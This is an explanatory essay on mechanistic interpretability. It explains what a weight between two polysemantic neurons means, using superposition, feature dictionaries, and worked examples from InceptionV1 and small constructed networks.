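# What a weight between two polysemantic neurons means

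## Neurons, weights and the problem of many meanings

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical function made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons after it. A training program, rather than a person, chooses the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network's answers are mostly right, so nobody knows in advance what any one weight is for.

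Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what the neurons and weights in a neural network do. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group at OpenAI, as does the question of what a weight means when the neurons at both ends have several meanings. *Zoom In* described weights inside an image classifier that a person could read almost like a diagram, but also neurons for which this kind of reading doesn't work.

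### What a weight does

A neuron takes the activations (the outputs) x₁, x₂, … xₙ of neurons in the layer before it and computes

y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each w is a weight. The bias b is a constant that raises or lowers the sum. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a bias of −0.2. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum drops to −0.4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron does not fire. An input excites the neuron if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. Before the ReLU, the neuron only adds, so each input neuron contributes exactly its activation times its weight. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020)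 uses this fact to work out why a particular picture excites a particular neuron.

Most people who look inside neural networks start with activations, which are easier to study than weights. But activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A complete account based only on activations would have to cover every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels or words. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which may be enormous (the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights) but is finite and covers every input the program could receive. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison and adds one with neuroscience. Biologists put great effort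 into mapping which brain cells connect to which, and their maps still lack the sign and size of each connection, whereas all of this information is stored in a file for an artificial network.

A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, on Olah's account, a weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, and a person can understand it only by understanding both activations.

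### A weight that can be read

The best-known example of a weight between two neurons with clear meanings comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. One of its earlier layers, mixed3b, contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. These neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept, a property of the input that a person can name.

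That description needed checking, since a neuron that fires on clocks and plates might be doing something other than detecting curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures, then compared the labels with the activations of one neuron, 3b:379. The strongest activations came from curves at the right orientation, and simple drawings of curves drove the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Weak activations were harder to interpret. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, because many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves. The neuron could still have a rare second role, as Olah and colleagues concede, but it is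 unlikely to represent a second concept as strongly as the first.

The neurons that feed these curve detectors include simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between an early detector and a later one is a small grid of weights (here five by five), one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the grid has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point along the large curve, a small piece of curve at the matching angle counts as evidence for the large one. When the early detector has the opposing orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

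These weights amount to a method for detecting curves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested this method by setting the weights of a small network by hand to follow it. The hand-set neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the learned ones do, over a range of radii and orientations. This result would be unlikely if the reading of the weights were badly wrong.

This reading is a simplification. InceptionV1 passes the earlier layer's output through a narrow intermediate layer, so the grids that Olah and colleagues present are the product of two sets of weights, with one ReLU left out. They also report many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. Still, the central claim holds that a person who knows what the two neurons respond to can learn something about curves from the weight between them.

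### Neurons with several meanings

Higher up in the same network, layer mixed4e contains a neuron called 4e:55. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic.

A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to many kinds of balls, which look quite different, and another that responds to dog heads facing either way. In each case, one concept covers all the examples. Perhaps cats and cars share something too that people haven't named.

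The evidence against this comes mainly from feature visualization, a technique that starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to make a chosen neuron fire more. Every detail in the result is there to raise the activation, so the image shows what makes the neuron fire rather than what merely appears alongside it. Used alone, the technique tends to produce one extreme example. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) therefore generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from each other as well. For unit 55 of mixed4e they got cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues looked at the neuron again in 2020 and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in between.

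AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, explains the reasoning with a hypothetical shared property, sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, images of other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also excite it. Experiments of this sort on such neurons produce only the cats and the cars. This evidence is not conclusive, because it relies on other sleek things failing to appear. *Feature Visualization* also notes that the reward for variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to the images. But real photographs that excite the neuron show the same mixture, and no one has proposed a shared property that fits.

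Olah objects to counting "cat or car" as a concept merely because one can define a function that is high for either. Under such a definition, any mixture of features would be another feature, whereas a car detector seems to correspond to something real in the world and a cat-and-car detector seems arbitrary. The usual way to separate the two is to define a feature as a direction in the layer's activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons. A feature may coincide with a single neuron, as the curves do, or run across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other features.

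### Why a network would mix its features

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too.

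*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of when sharing is worth the errors it causes. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as at most one is present. If both are present, they cancel, h is 0, and both are read as absent. When each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to use h for only one feature and always report the other as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

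Most concepts that matter to an image or language model are rare in this sense, or sparse. Few photographs contain a car, and far fewer sentences mention any particular person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial sparse features and found that ordinary training produced such arrangements. When they trained a network to represent five common features of varying importance in two dimensions, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. With five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. This requires the ReLU, which cuts off negative interference and, with a slightly negative bias, removes small positive interference too. Networks without it never stored more features than they had dimensions.

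They also had networks compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with only 40 neurons between input and output. The networks produced a useful approximation, and many of their neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far these results apply to full-sized networks.

A circuit in InceptionV1 appears to do the same thing in a real model. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, which combines windows in the upper part of its view with wheels in the lower part. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to a clean car neuron as one would expect. Olah and colleagues argue that difficulty telling cars from dogs does not explain the mixing, because the network had already separated them one layer earlier.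 They think the mixing saves neurons that InceptionV1 can use for other tasks, such as telling apart the hundred or so dog breeds in its training data. Later layers can recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

Superposition can explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the simplest example. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and anyone who finds the right axes can separate them completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also cites work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. When there are more features than neurons,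 however, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the features cannot each have a neuron to themselves. Neither 4e:55 nor the car circuit establishes how many features those layers hold. But mixed neurons make a weight hard to read whatever caused the mixing.

### Twenty-five connections in one number

A positive weight from the clean car detector to one of those dog neurons in the next layer carries the car feature forward, in a neuron that also represents dogs. Reading the weight in the way that worked for curves, a researcher would wrongly take it to mean that a car is evidence for a dog. The weight's value is the same under either reading, so the researcher can choose between them only by knowing the rest of the circuit.

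In that example, only one of the two neurons is polysemantic. When both are, each concept at one end pairs with each concept at the other. Olah and colleagues write that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that is effectively "25 connections that can't be considered individually". Some of these pairs may be the reason training gave the weight its value, while others may be connected only because they share that weight. Between monosemantic neurons, each pair of concepts would have its own weight, which could be positive for one pair and zero for another. Here all 25 pairs share one weight, so changing it for one pair changes it for the other 24.

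A related difficulty is deciding which weights to look at. Researchers usually begin with the largest, because a neuron has too many inputs to examine them all. That is sensible when each feature has its own neuron. But a feature spread over many neurons can exert a strong effect through many weights, none of which is large. Voss and colleagues suspect, with polysemantic neurons in mind, that the long tail of small weights may hide something important.

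The problem is worse in language models. Elhage and colleagues report that clean neurons seem to be rare in them, whereas early InceptionV1 has many. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads its input from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output back into it. Neurons in different layers therefore affect each other through this vector. Features can overlap there as well, because the vector has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it.

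In 2020 Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme and suggested two possible solutions. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network so that each feature gets its own unit, or train networks that don't mix features in the first place. Unfolding has since had some success in InceptionV1, the network where the problem came up. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which learn feature directions from a layer's activations, to the network's early layers. One neuron in layer mixed3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations split into two ordinary curve features, plus a leftover double-curve feature that shrank as Gorton increased the pressure for sparsity. Gorton gives examples but no systematic count. The examples concern what the neurons represent, and the weights on either side still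 connect neurons. Finding what such a weight does for one curve feature and not the other therefore requires working out each feature's share of it.

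## How one weight is shared among many concept pairs

Anyone who knows the feature directions at both ends of a weight can calculate each feature's share of it. But this only partly answers what the weight means, because people use "means" in three senses.

### Arithmetic, semantic and functional meaning

The arithmetic meaning of a weight is the amount it adds to the target neuron's input for each unit of the source neuron's activation. The semantic meaning is the link it makes between two concepts, such as a small piece of curve and a large curve in InceptionV1. The functional meaning is whether the network needs the weight to perform well, which researchers can test by removing it and checking whether the answers get worse.

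Only the arithmetic meaning can be read from the weight alone, without knowing what either neuron responds to. Even then, the weight's size depends on the scale of the source neuron. Doubling that neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving all its outgoing weights leaves the input to every later neuron unchanged. The semantic meaning also depends on what both neurons represent. The functional meaning depends on the rest of the network, which may contain another route that does the same job, and on the inputs used to measure performance.

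All three match for the curve detectors. The weights along the curve are positive, they link curves to curves, and a hand-set copy of them also detects curves. But a weight can have a clear semantic meaning and no useful function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in the AI company Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives an example. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer and multiplied out its matrices to get a connection from each input token (a word or piece of a word) to each possible next token, so both ends of a connection have an obvious meaning. The strongest connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which looks like a word completion. Yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

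### The connection between two features

Let a be the list of activations in a layer of source neurons, and let W be the matrix of weights to the next layer, with the entry Wᵢⱼ running from source neuron j to target neuron i. The inputs to the target neurons, before the ReLU, are

z = Wa + b

Suppose that each source feature has a direction d, which lists how strongly each source neuron fires when the feature is present at strength 1. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if the directions of all the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength, add up to the activations. With two features at strengths f₁ and f₂, that gives a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, and therefore

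z = f₁Wd₁ + f₂Wd₂ + b

Each source feature thus makes its own separate contribution to z. To find out what this contribution means in the target layer, one needs a way to measure how much of a target feature z contains. A read-off direction r does this. It has one number for each target neuron, and multiplying each neuron's input by its number and adding up the results gives the strength of the target feature. The connection from the source feature to the target feature is therefore

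rᵀWd = the sum, over all pairs of neurons, of rᵢWᵢⱼdⱼ

The connection between two features is a sum with one term for each weight between the two layers, so two layers of 100 neurons give 10,000 terms. Each term is the weight multiplied by how strongly the source feature drives the source neuron and by how much the target neuron counts in reading off the target feature. A weight therefore contributes to every pair of features for which the other two factors are not zero.

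Olah and colleagues give essentially this formula in the glossary definition of a circuit in *Zoom In*. The edge between two neurons is the weight, and the edge between two directions n₁ and n₂ is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, with the directions written as rows rather than columns. If both directions are single neurons, every term but one is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary weight.

The glossary does not specify whether the target direction should be the one that represents the feature or the one that reads it off. The two are the same if the feature directions have length 1 and lie at right angles, but otherwise they generally differ. Shi and colleagues distinguish them, and divide the result of a read-off into the signal from the intended feature, cross-talk from other features that overlap with the read-off direction, and a residual from anything the features do not account for.

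### Cats, cars, pets and vehicles

A small constructed example shows how the terms add up. Two source neurons, A1 and A2, each respond to both cats and cars, so they are polysemantic. A cat gives them activations of (2, 1) and a car gives them (1, 2). Two target neurons, B1 and B2, represent a pet as (2, 1) and a vehicle as (1, 2). The weights from A1 to B1 and from A2 to B2 are 1, and the other two weights are 0. W is therefore the identity matrix, and because there are no biases, the B neurons copy the A neurons.

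A1 prefers cats and B1 prefers pets, so a natural label for the weight between them is "cats are pets". Checking that label requires the read-off directions. The read-off for pets should give 1 for the pet pattern and 0 for the vehicle pattern, so 2r₁ + r₂ = 1 and r₁ + 2r₂ = 0, which gives (2/3, −1/3). The negative number makes activity in B2 count against a pet, because vehicles drive B2 harder than pets do. Similarly, the read-off for vehicles is (−1/3, 2/3).

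Each share in the table below is the read-off number times the weight times the source activation. For example, the share for A1→B1 and the pair cat→pet is 2/3 × 1 × 2 = 4/3.

| Connection | Share from A1→B1 | Share from A2→B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat→pet | +4/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| cat→vehicle | −2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |
| car→pet | +2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| car→vehicle | −1/3 | +4/3 | 1 |

Together, the two weights give sensible totals, in which cat connects to pet, car connects to vehicle, and there are no other connections. Neither weight produces this result by itself. The A1→B1 weight makes the cat→pet connection too strong and also connects car to pet. The A2→B2 weight corrects both errors. Car has no overall connection to pet because the two weights' contributions to that pair cancel.

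Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Someone who trusted the label "cats are pets" would expect deleting A1→B1 to remove only the connection from cat to pet. The deletion actually leaves the A2→B2 column of the table, where a cat registers as two thirds of a vehicle and minus one third of a pet, and a car registers as more of a vehicle than before.

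Any other change to this weight also alters all four connections, always in the ratio 4 : −2 : 2 : −1. To strengthen cat→pet alone, one has to adjust every weight in the matrix, including the crossing weights that started at zero. An increase of 0.3, for instance, requires adding 0.4 to A1→B1, −0.2 to A2→B1, 0.2 to A1→B2 and −0.1 to A2→B2. (Some methods for interpreting networks look for coordinated patterns of this kind, splitting the whole matrix into parts with separate functions.)

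The choice of target direction matters here too. Putting the pet and vehicle patterns themselves into the glossary's formula, instead of the read-off directions, gives a connection of 5 from cat to pet and 4 from cat to vehicle. The 4 reflects how similar the pet and vehicle patterns are, and doesn't mean that cats are strong evidence for vehicles. A later neuron that used the read-off for vehicles would receive nothing from a cat.

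### The same weights with another dictionary

Now suppose that B1 alone represents pets and B2 alone represents vehicles, so that the target directions, which are also the read-off directions, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Nothing else changes, including the network, but the connections are now 2 for cat→pet, 1 for cat→vehicle, 1 for car→pet (up from 0) and 2 for car→vehicle. The A1→B1 weight now contributes 2 to cat→pet, 1 to car→pet, and nothing to either connection with vehicles.

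Both dictionaries describe the activity of the B neurons exactly. A cat produces the activity (2, 1), which is one unit of pet in the original dictionary and two units of pet plus one of vehicle in the new one. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside this matrix. If B1 and B2 fire only in the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2), the original dictionary needs one feature per input and the new one needs two, so methods that look for sparse explanations would select the original. The next layer also provides evidence. A neuron there with incoming weights of 2/3 from B1 and −1/3 from B2 would compute the original dictionary's value for pet. If the next layer instead uses B1 alone to detect pets, then a car does produce half as much pet signal as a cat, as in the new dictionary.

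*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes each feature as having a code, a set of neurons that represent it, and argues that researchers can find these codes in the weight matrices without any information about activations. This is compatible with the example, which shows only that the concepts cannot be read from the weights between these two layers alone. A code is a pattern across many weights, and the identity matrix has no pattern that would favour one dictionary over the other, but other weights in the network might have one. For instance, the connections that feed A1 and A2 could show that parts of a cat excite A1 twice as much as A2.

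In some parts of a network, even the individual numbers are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a word embedding (the vector that represents a word) and undo it in the weights applied to the embedding without changing the model's output. If A1 and A2 were two positions in such a vector rather than neurons, one could rewrite the cat as (1, 0) and the car as (0, 1). The weight from A1 to B1 would then be 2 instead of 1, and the weight from A1 to B2 would be 1 instead of 0, but the B neurons would behave exactly as before. The same is true of the residual stream of a transformer, but not of a layer of ReLU neurons, which Elhage and colleagues describe as having a privileged basis. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change which values it sets to zero.

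### Can one weight have a concept-pair meaning?

The argument that it cannot has three premises:

1. Each of the two neurons responds to several concepts.
2. The weight multiplies the source neuron's activation by the same number whichever concept caused it, and the result goes into an input that all the target neuron's concepts share.
3. Dividing this contribution among the concept pairs requires a dictionary, which the weight does not contain.

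It follows that the weight does not represent any particular pair of concepts. Premise 2 is true by the definition of a neuron, but the other two premises are weaker than they look, and the conclusion also depends on what happens at the ReLU.

Premise 1 is a matter of degree, since many neurons may come close to representing a single feature. Suppose a cat gives activations of (1, 0.1) and a car gives (0.1, 1), with pets and vehicles represented the same way. The A1→B1 weight contributes about 1.01 to cat→pet, 0.10 to car→pet, −0.10 to cat→vehicle and −0.01 to car→vehicle. "Cats are pets" is a fair label for this weight, though errors of 10 per cent can still add up across a large layer.

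A neuron's minor responses may not affect the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour for both. By that standard, a neuron that fires for cars but affects only the network's answers about cats is not polysemantic.

Another reply is that a single input may contain only one of the concepts. If a photograph shows a cat and no car, the whole signal along the A1→B1 weight comes from the cat. This would usually be the case for rare concepts. If cats and cars each appear in 1 per cent of images, independently, then 99.5 per cent of the images with either one have only one. This identifies the concept at the source end of the weight for one input, but the same reading may not hold for the next. It doesn't settle the target end, where the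 weight still adds 4/3 to the read-off for pets and subtracts 2/3 from the read-off for vehicles. A large layer also has many features active at once. If 1,000 features each appear in 1 per cent of inputs, the average input contains ten, and any of them that share the source neuron also share the weight.

Premise 3 is much weaker if the dictionary is known, because we can then list exactly how much each weight contributes to each connection, as in the table above. In that case, the argument shows only that a weight contributes to many concept pairs instead of just one.

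For a trained network, the dictionary is usually an estimate. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features in six levels, from detecting a feature in the activations to having an account that predicts how the network will respond to new interventions. Recovering the correct directions is the third level, above reading a feature's value accurately. They cite theoretical work in which even the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under stringent conditions on sparsity. A correct direction may also capture only part of how the network represents a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a language model might represent refusal across several layers and components, even though researchers have found one direction that can increase or reduce refusal. If so, a connection calculated from that direction would leave out the other parts of the representation.

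rᵀWd describes only the input to the target neurons, and the ReLU can change how that input affects their output. In the example so far, every input was positive, so the ReLU changed nothing. If B1 and B2 each have a bias of −1.5, a cat alone produces inputs of 0.5 and −0.5, so B1 outputs 0.5 and B2 outputs 0. A car alone produces the reverse. For a car alone, the A1→B1 weight still adds 1 to B1's input, but B1 outputs 0 with or without the weight. For a cat alone, deleting the weight reduces B1's output from 0.5 to 0.

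On images with only one of the two concepts, the weight matters for cats but not for cars. In this sense, a weight between two neurons can have one meaning even though the source neuron has two. But when an image contains both, B1's input is 1.5 and the car's whole contribution gets through. The car's effect on B1 depends on whether there is also a cat, so no fixed number can describe the connection from car to B1.

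With these biases, the original target dictionary also stops working after the ReLU. A cat produces (0.5, 0), which is not a multiple of the pet pattern (2, 1). The target layer needs a new dictionary, in which each neuron has one meaning as long as cats and cars do not appear together.

All of this assumes that concepts have directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this assumption as perhaps its more fundamental difference from Elhage and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews evidence on both sides and treats the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Where it fails, d and r are undefined, so the formula does not apply.

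The argument is right only that a weight has no meaning in terms of concept pairs without a dictionary. Given a dictionary, the weight has a definite share in each connection before the ReLU, but whether that share has any effect may depend on the input.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

All four neurons in the original example are polysemantic, but the example does not involve superposition, because each layer has two features and two dimensions. The read-off directions separate the concepts exactly, even though the cat and car directions are only 37 degrees apart. A change of basis can separate features that are not at right angles, as long as no feature direction is a weighted combination of the others.

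Elhage and colleagues turn this into a formal test. The feature directions form the columns of a matrix, and multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix gives a table of the overlaps between every pair of directions. The representation is in superposition if this table has no inverse. For cats and cars, the table has 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere. Its determinant is 25 − 16 = 9, which is not zero, so it has an inverse. If a third concept shares the same two neurons, the determinant is zero whatever direction the concept has.

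Separating the two concepts exactly makes the readout more sensitive to noise in the activations. If cats were the only concept, one could read them off with the direction (2/5, 1/5), which also gives 1 for a cat. However, this direction gives 4/5 for a car. The direction (2/3, −1/3) gives 0 for a car, but it is longer and amplifies random noise 5/3 times as much as the first. In Shi and colleagues' terms, it removes the cross-talk but enlarges the residual.

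Definitions of superposition differ. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require that each feature overlap with at least one other and that some decoder recover every feature accurately. Cats and cars meet both conditions, but the paper states its definition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, which excludes this example. Shi and colleagues use the same two conditions and also count the recoverable features per dimension. That number is 1 here, and it can exceed 1 only when there are more features than dimensions.

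The number of concepts matters more than their overlap when reading weights. Two concepts at each end give four connections, and the matrix has four weights, so anyone who knows the concepts' directions can convert between weights and connections without losing information. Five concepts at each end would give 25 connections for the same four weights, so training could not set each connection independently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the general idea that a polysemantic network is a compressed version of a hypothetical larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. The larger network's weights are the ones we would like to read. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls the resulting overlap between connections weight superposition, and warns that it can create connections with no useful function.

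When concepts share connections, the effect of one concept on another can be useful rather than an error. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

Neurons can also mix concepts because the computation uses the mixtures. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Each of these neurons looks polysemantic to a researcher who varies x and y one at a time, even though there are only two quantities. Rewriting the weights in terms of x and y would hide the sums and differences the method uses.

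It is hard to tell which of these cases applies to a real network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in layers without superposition, so finding them in a layer does not show that the layer is in superposition.

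## Reading circuits directly from neurons

A learned dictionary introduces its own errors, which is a reason to study how much can be learned from a network's existing neurons. Researchers have read some circuits this way even where the neurons are polysemantic, but they usually had to read many weights together.

### Labels, large weights and products of weights

*Zoom In* and its sequels relied on a routine that *Visualizing Weights* describes in detail. A researcher picks a neuron, finds the neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights to it, and labels both ends of each weight with feature visualizations. For a polysemantic neuron, the image shows either a mixture of its meanings or only one of them, so the label is not enough to determine what the weight is for.

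Researchers can sometimes skip the polysemantic neurons. The curve detector grids skip one of InceptionV1's bottlenecks, which are narrow intermediate layers whose neurons are often polysemantic because so much information has to fit into them. If W₁ holds the weights into a bottleneck and W₂ the weights out of it, the product W₂W₁ connects the wide layers on either side. *Visualizing Weights* calls these products expanded weights. In practice, the researchers compute them as gradients, after replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

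Expanded weights can also show what several connections do together. Neuron 208 in layer mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights back one more layer shows that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the neuron's receptive field.

There are still too many weights to inspect one at a time. Non-negative matrix factorization reduces a large table of weights to a few patterns that are added together, never subtracted. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are a family of neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. For six of these detectors, two patterns account for much of the weight from an earlier layer. One pattern consists of neurons that respond to fine texture, and the other of neurons that respond to smoothness.

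But a pattern found this way can itself be polysemantic. It is also a mixture of neurons, so no ReLU acts on it as a whole. And if each neuron's weights have their own set of patterns, the patterns are hard to combine into a picture of the whole network.

### A real influence that adds up to zero

Leaving out the ReLU can hide a connection completely. Boundary detectors, such as neuron 345 in mixed3b, respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. They do this by combining high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways.

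In a simplified version, let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One detector computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and the boundary neuron adds the two. It outputs 2 both when L = 3 and R = 1 and when L = 1 and R = 3. More texture on the left raises the output when L is larger than R and lowers it when L is smaller. But multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0 for L and −1 + 1 = 0 for R, as if texture had no effect.

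*Visualizing Weights* reports this cancellation in InceptionV1. A neuron two layers before the boundary detector strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors in between, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector are almost zero. The article suggests looking instead at the gradient between the two neurons for a particular image, or sorting the gradients from many images into typical cases. With either method, the value of the connection depends on the image.

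Choosing the largest weights also leaves out the many small ones, which may be an important part of a circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have since trained language models with few connections, which removes most of the small weights, but an ordinary network may work differently.

### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A polysemantic neuron may have only one of its meanings on a given image, and the neurons that drive it can show which. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used this to split a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" ones. They took the 100 images that excited the neuron most. For each image, they calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the target neuron's activation. They then clustered these lists of contributions with a standard algorithm and made each cluster a virtual neuron. They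 assigned a new image to the cluster whose typical list was closest to its own.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNets, a family of image classifiers, this method separated lipstick from boars in one neuron and orcas from printed letters in another. Of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet-50, a few hundred looked clearly polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues checked the groups with CLIP, a separate network that gives similar codes to similar pictures. By this measure, their groups were purer than groups based on the activations of the neuron's own layer. They explain that activations reflect everything in a photograph, including boats and aeroplanes that have nothing to do with the neuron.

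The researcher has to choose the number of groups, and a neuron with three meanings does not split cleanly into two. CLIP can also separate images that share the feature a neuron responds to. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in different groups, although the neuron may be responding to the same shape in both.

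PURE shows which of a neuron's incoming weights carry the signal for each meaning. It helps less with the outgoing weights, because the virtual neurons still share them, along with a single activation. If the lipstick-and-boar neuron has a positive weight to the lipstick class, a boar raises the lipstick score too.

### Many ANDs in few neurons

Some concepts have no dedicated neuron even after splitting, because they exist only as a pattern across many neurons. The clearest examples come from networks that compute logical ANDs.

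Suppose a layer has to detect whether both features in each possible pair are present. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so this method needs 4,950 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that a layer can work with far fewer neurons if only a few features are present at once. In their construction, each neuron reads a small random set of features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1. It fires when at least two of its features are present, so a neuron that reads five features responds to ten pairs. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both present, a later layer averages all the neurons that read both. If both are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If features 1 and 3 are present instead, only the few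 neurons that also read feature 3 fire, so the average stays close to zero.

In a neuron that reads five features, the weight from feature 1 is 1 for all four pairs that include feature 1. The set of neurons that read both features in a pair identifies that pair.

This kind of sharing has a limit. A layer can represent exponentially many features, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n of them for tasks like these ANDs. The proof counts how many different tasks a network could perform with a given amount of stored information, and it allows for some mistakes. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the layer needs at least about log n weights for each feature it computes.

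Training does not necessarily find such a construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all the ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. Most weights in the theoretical construction are zero, but the trained networks were dense, and every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron used only two input weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible order.

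For any two inputs, this produces four kinds of neuron. The table gives their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present. A column headed "0.1, −0.25" is for neurons with a weight of 0.1 from the first input and −0.25 from the second.

| Inputs present | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.1 | −0.25, −0.25 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
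| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To compute the AND, the next layer adds the outputs of the two kinds of neuron with matching weights, subtracts the outputs of the two kinds with differing weights, and multiplies the result by 4. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons of each kind reduces it.

One neuron has weights of 0.1 from inputs 1 and 2 and −0.25 from input 3. The next layer adds this neuron's output when it computes "1 and 2" and subtracts it when it computes "1 and 3". The weight from input 1 therefore contributes evidence for "1 and 2" and against "1 and 3", and we cannot tell from its sign which conclusion it supports.

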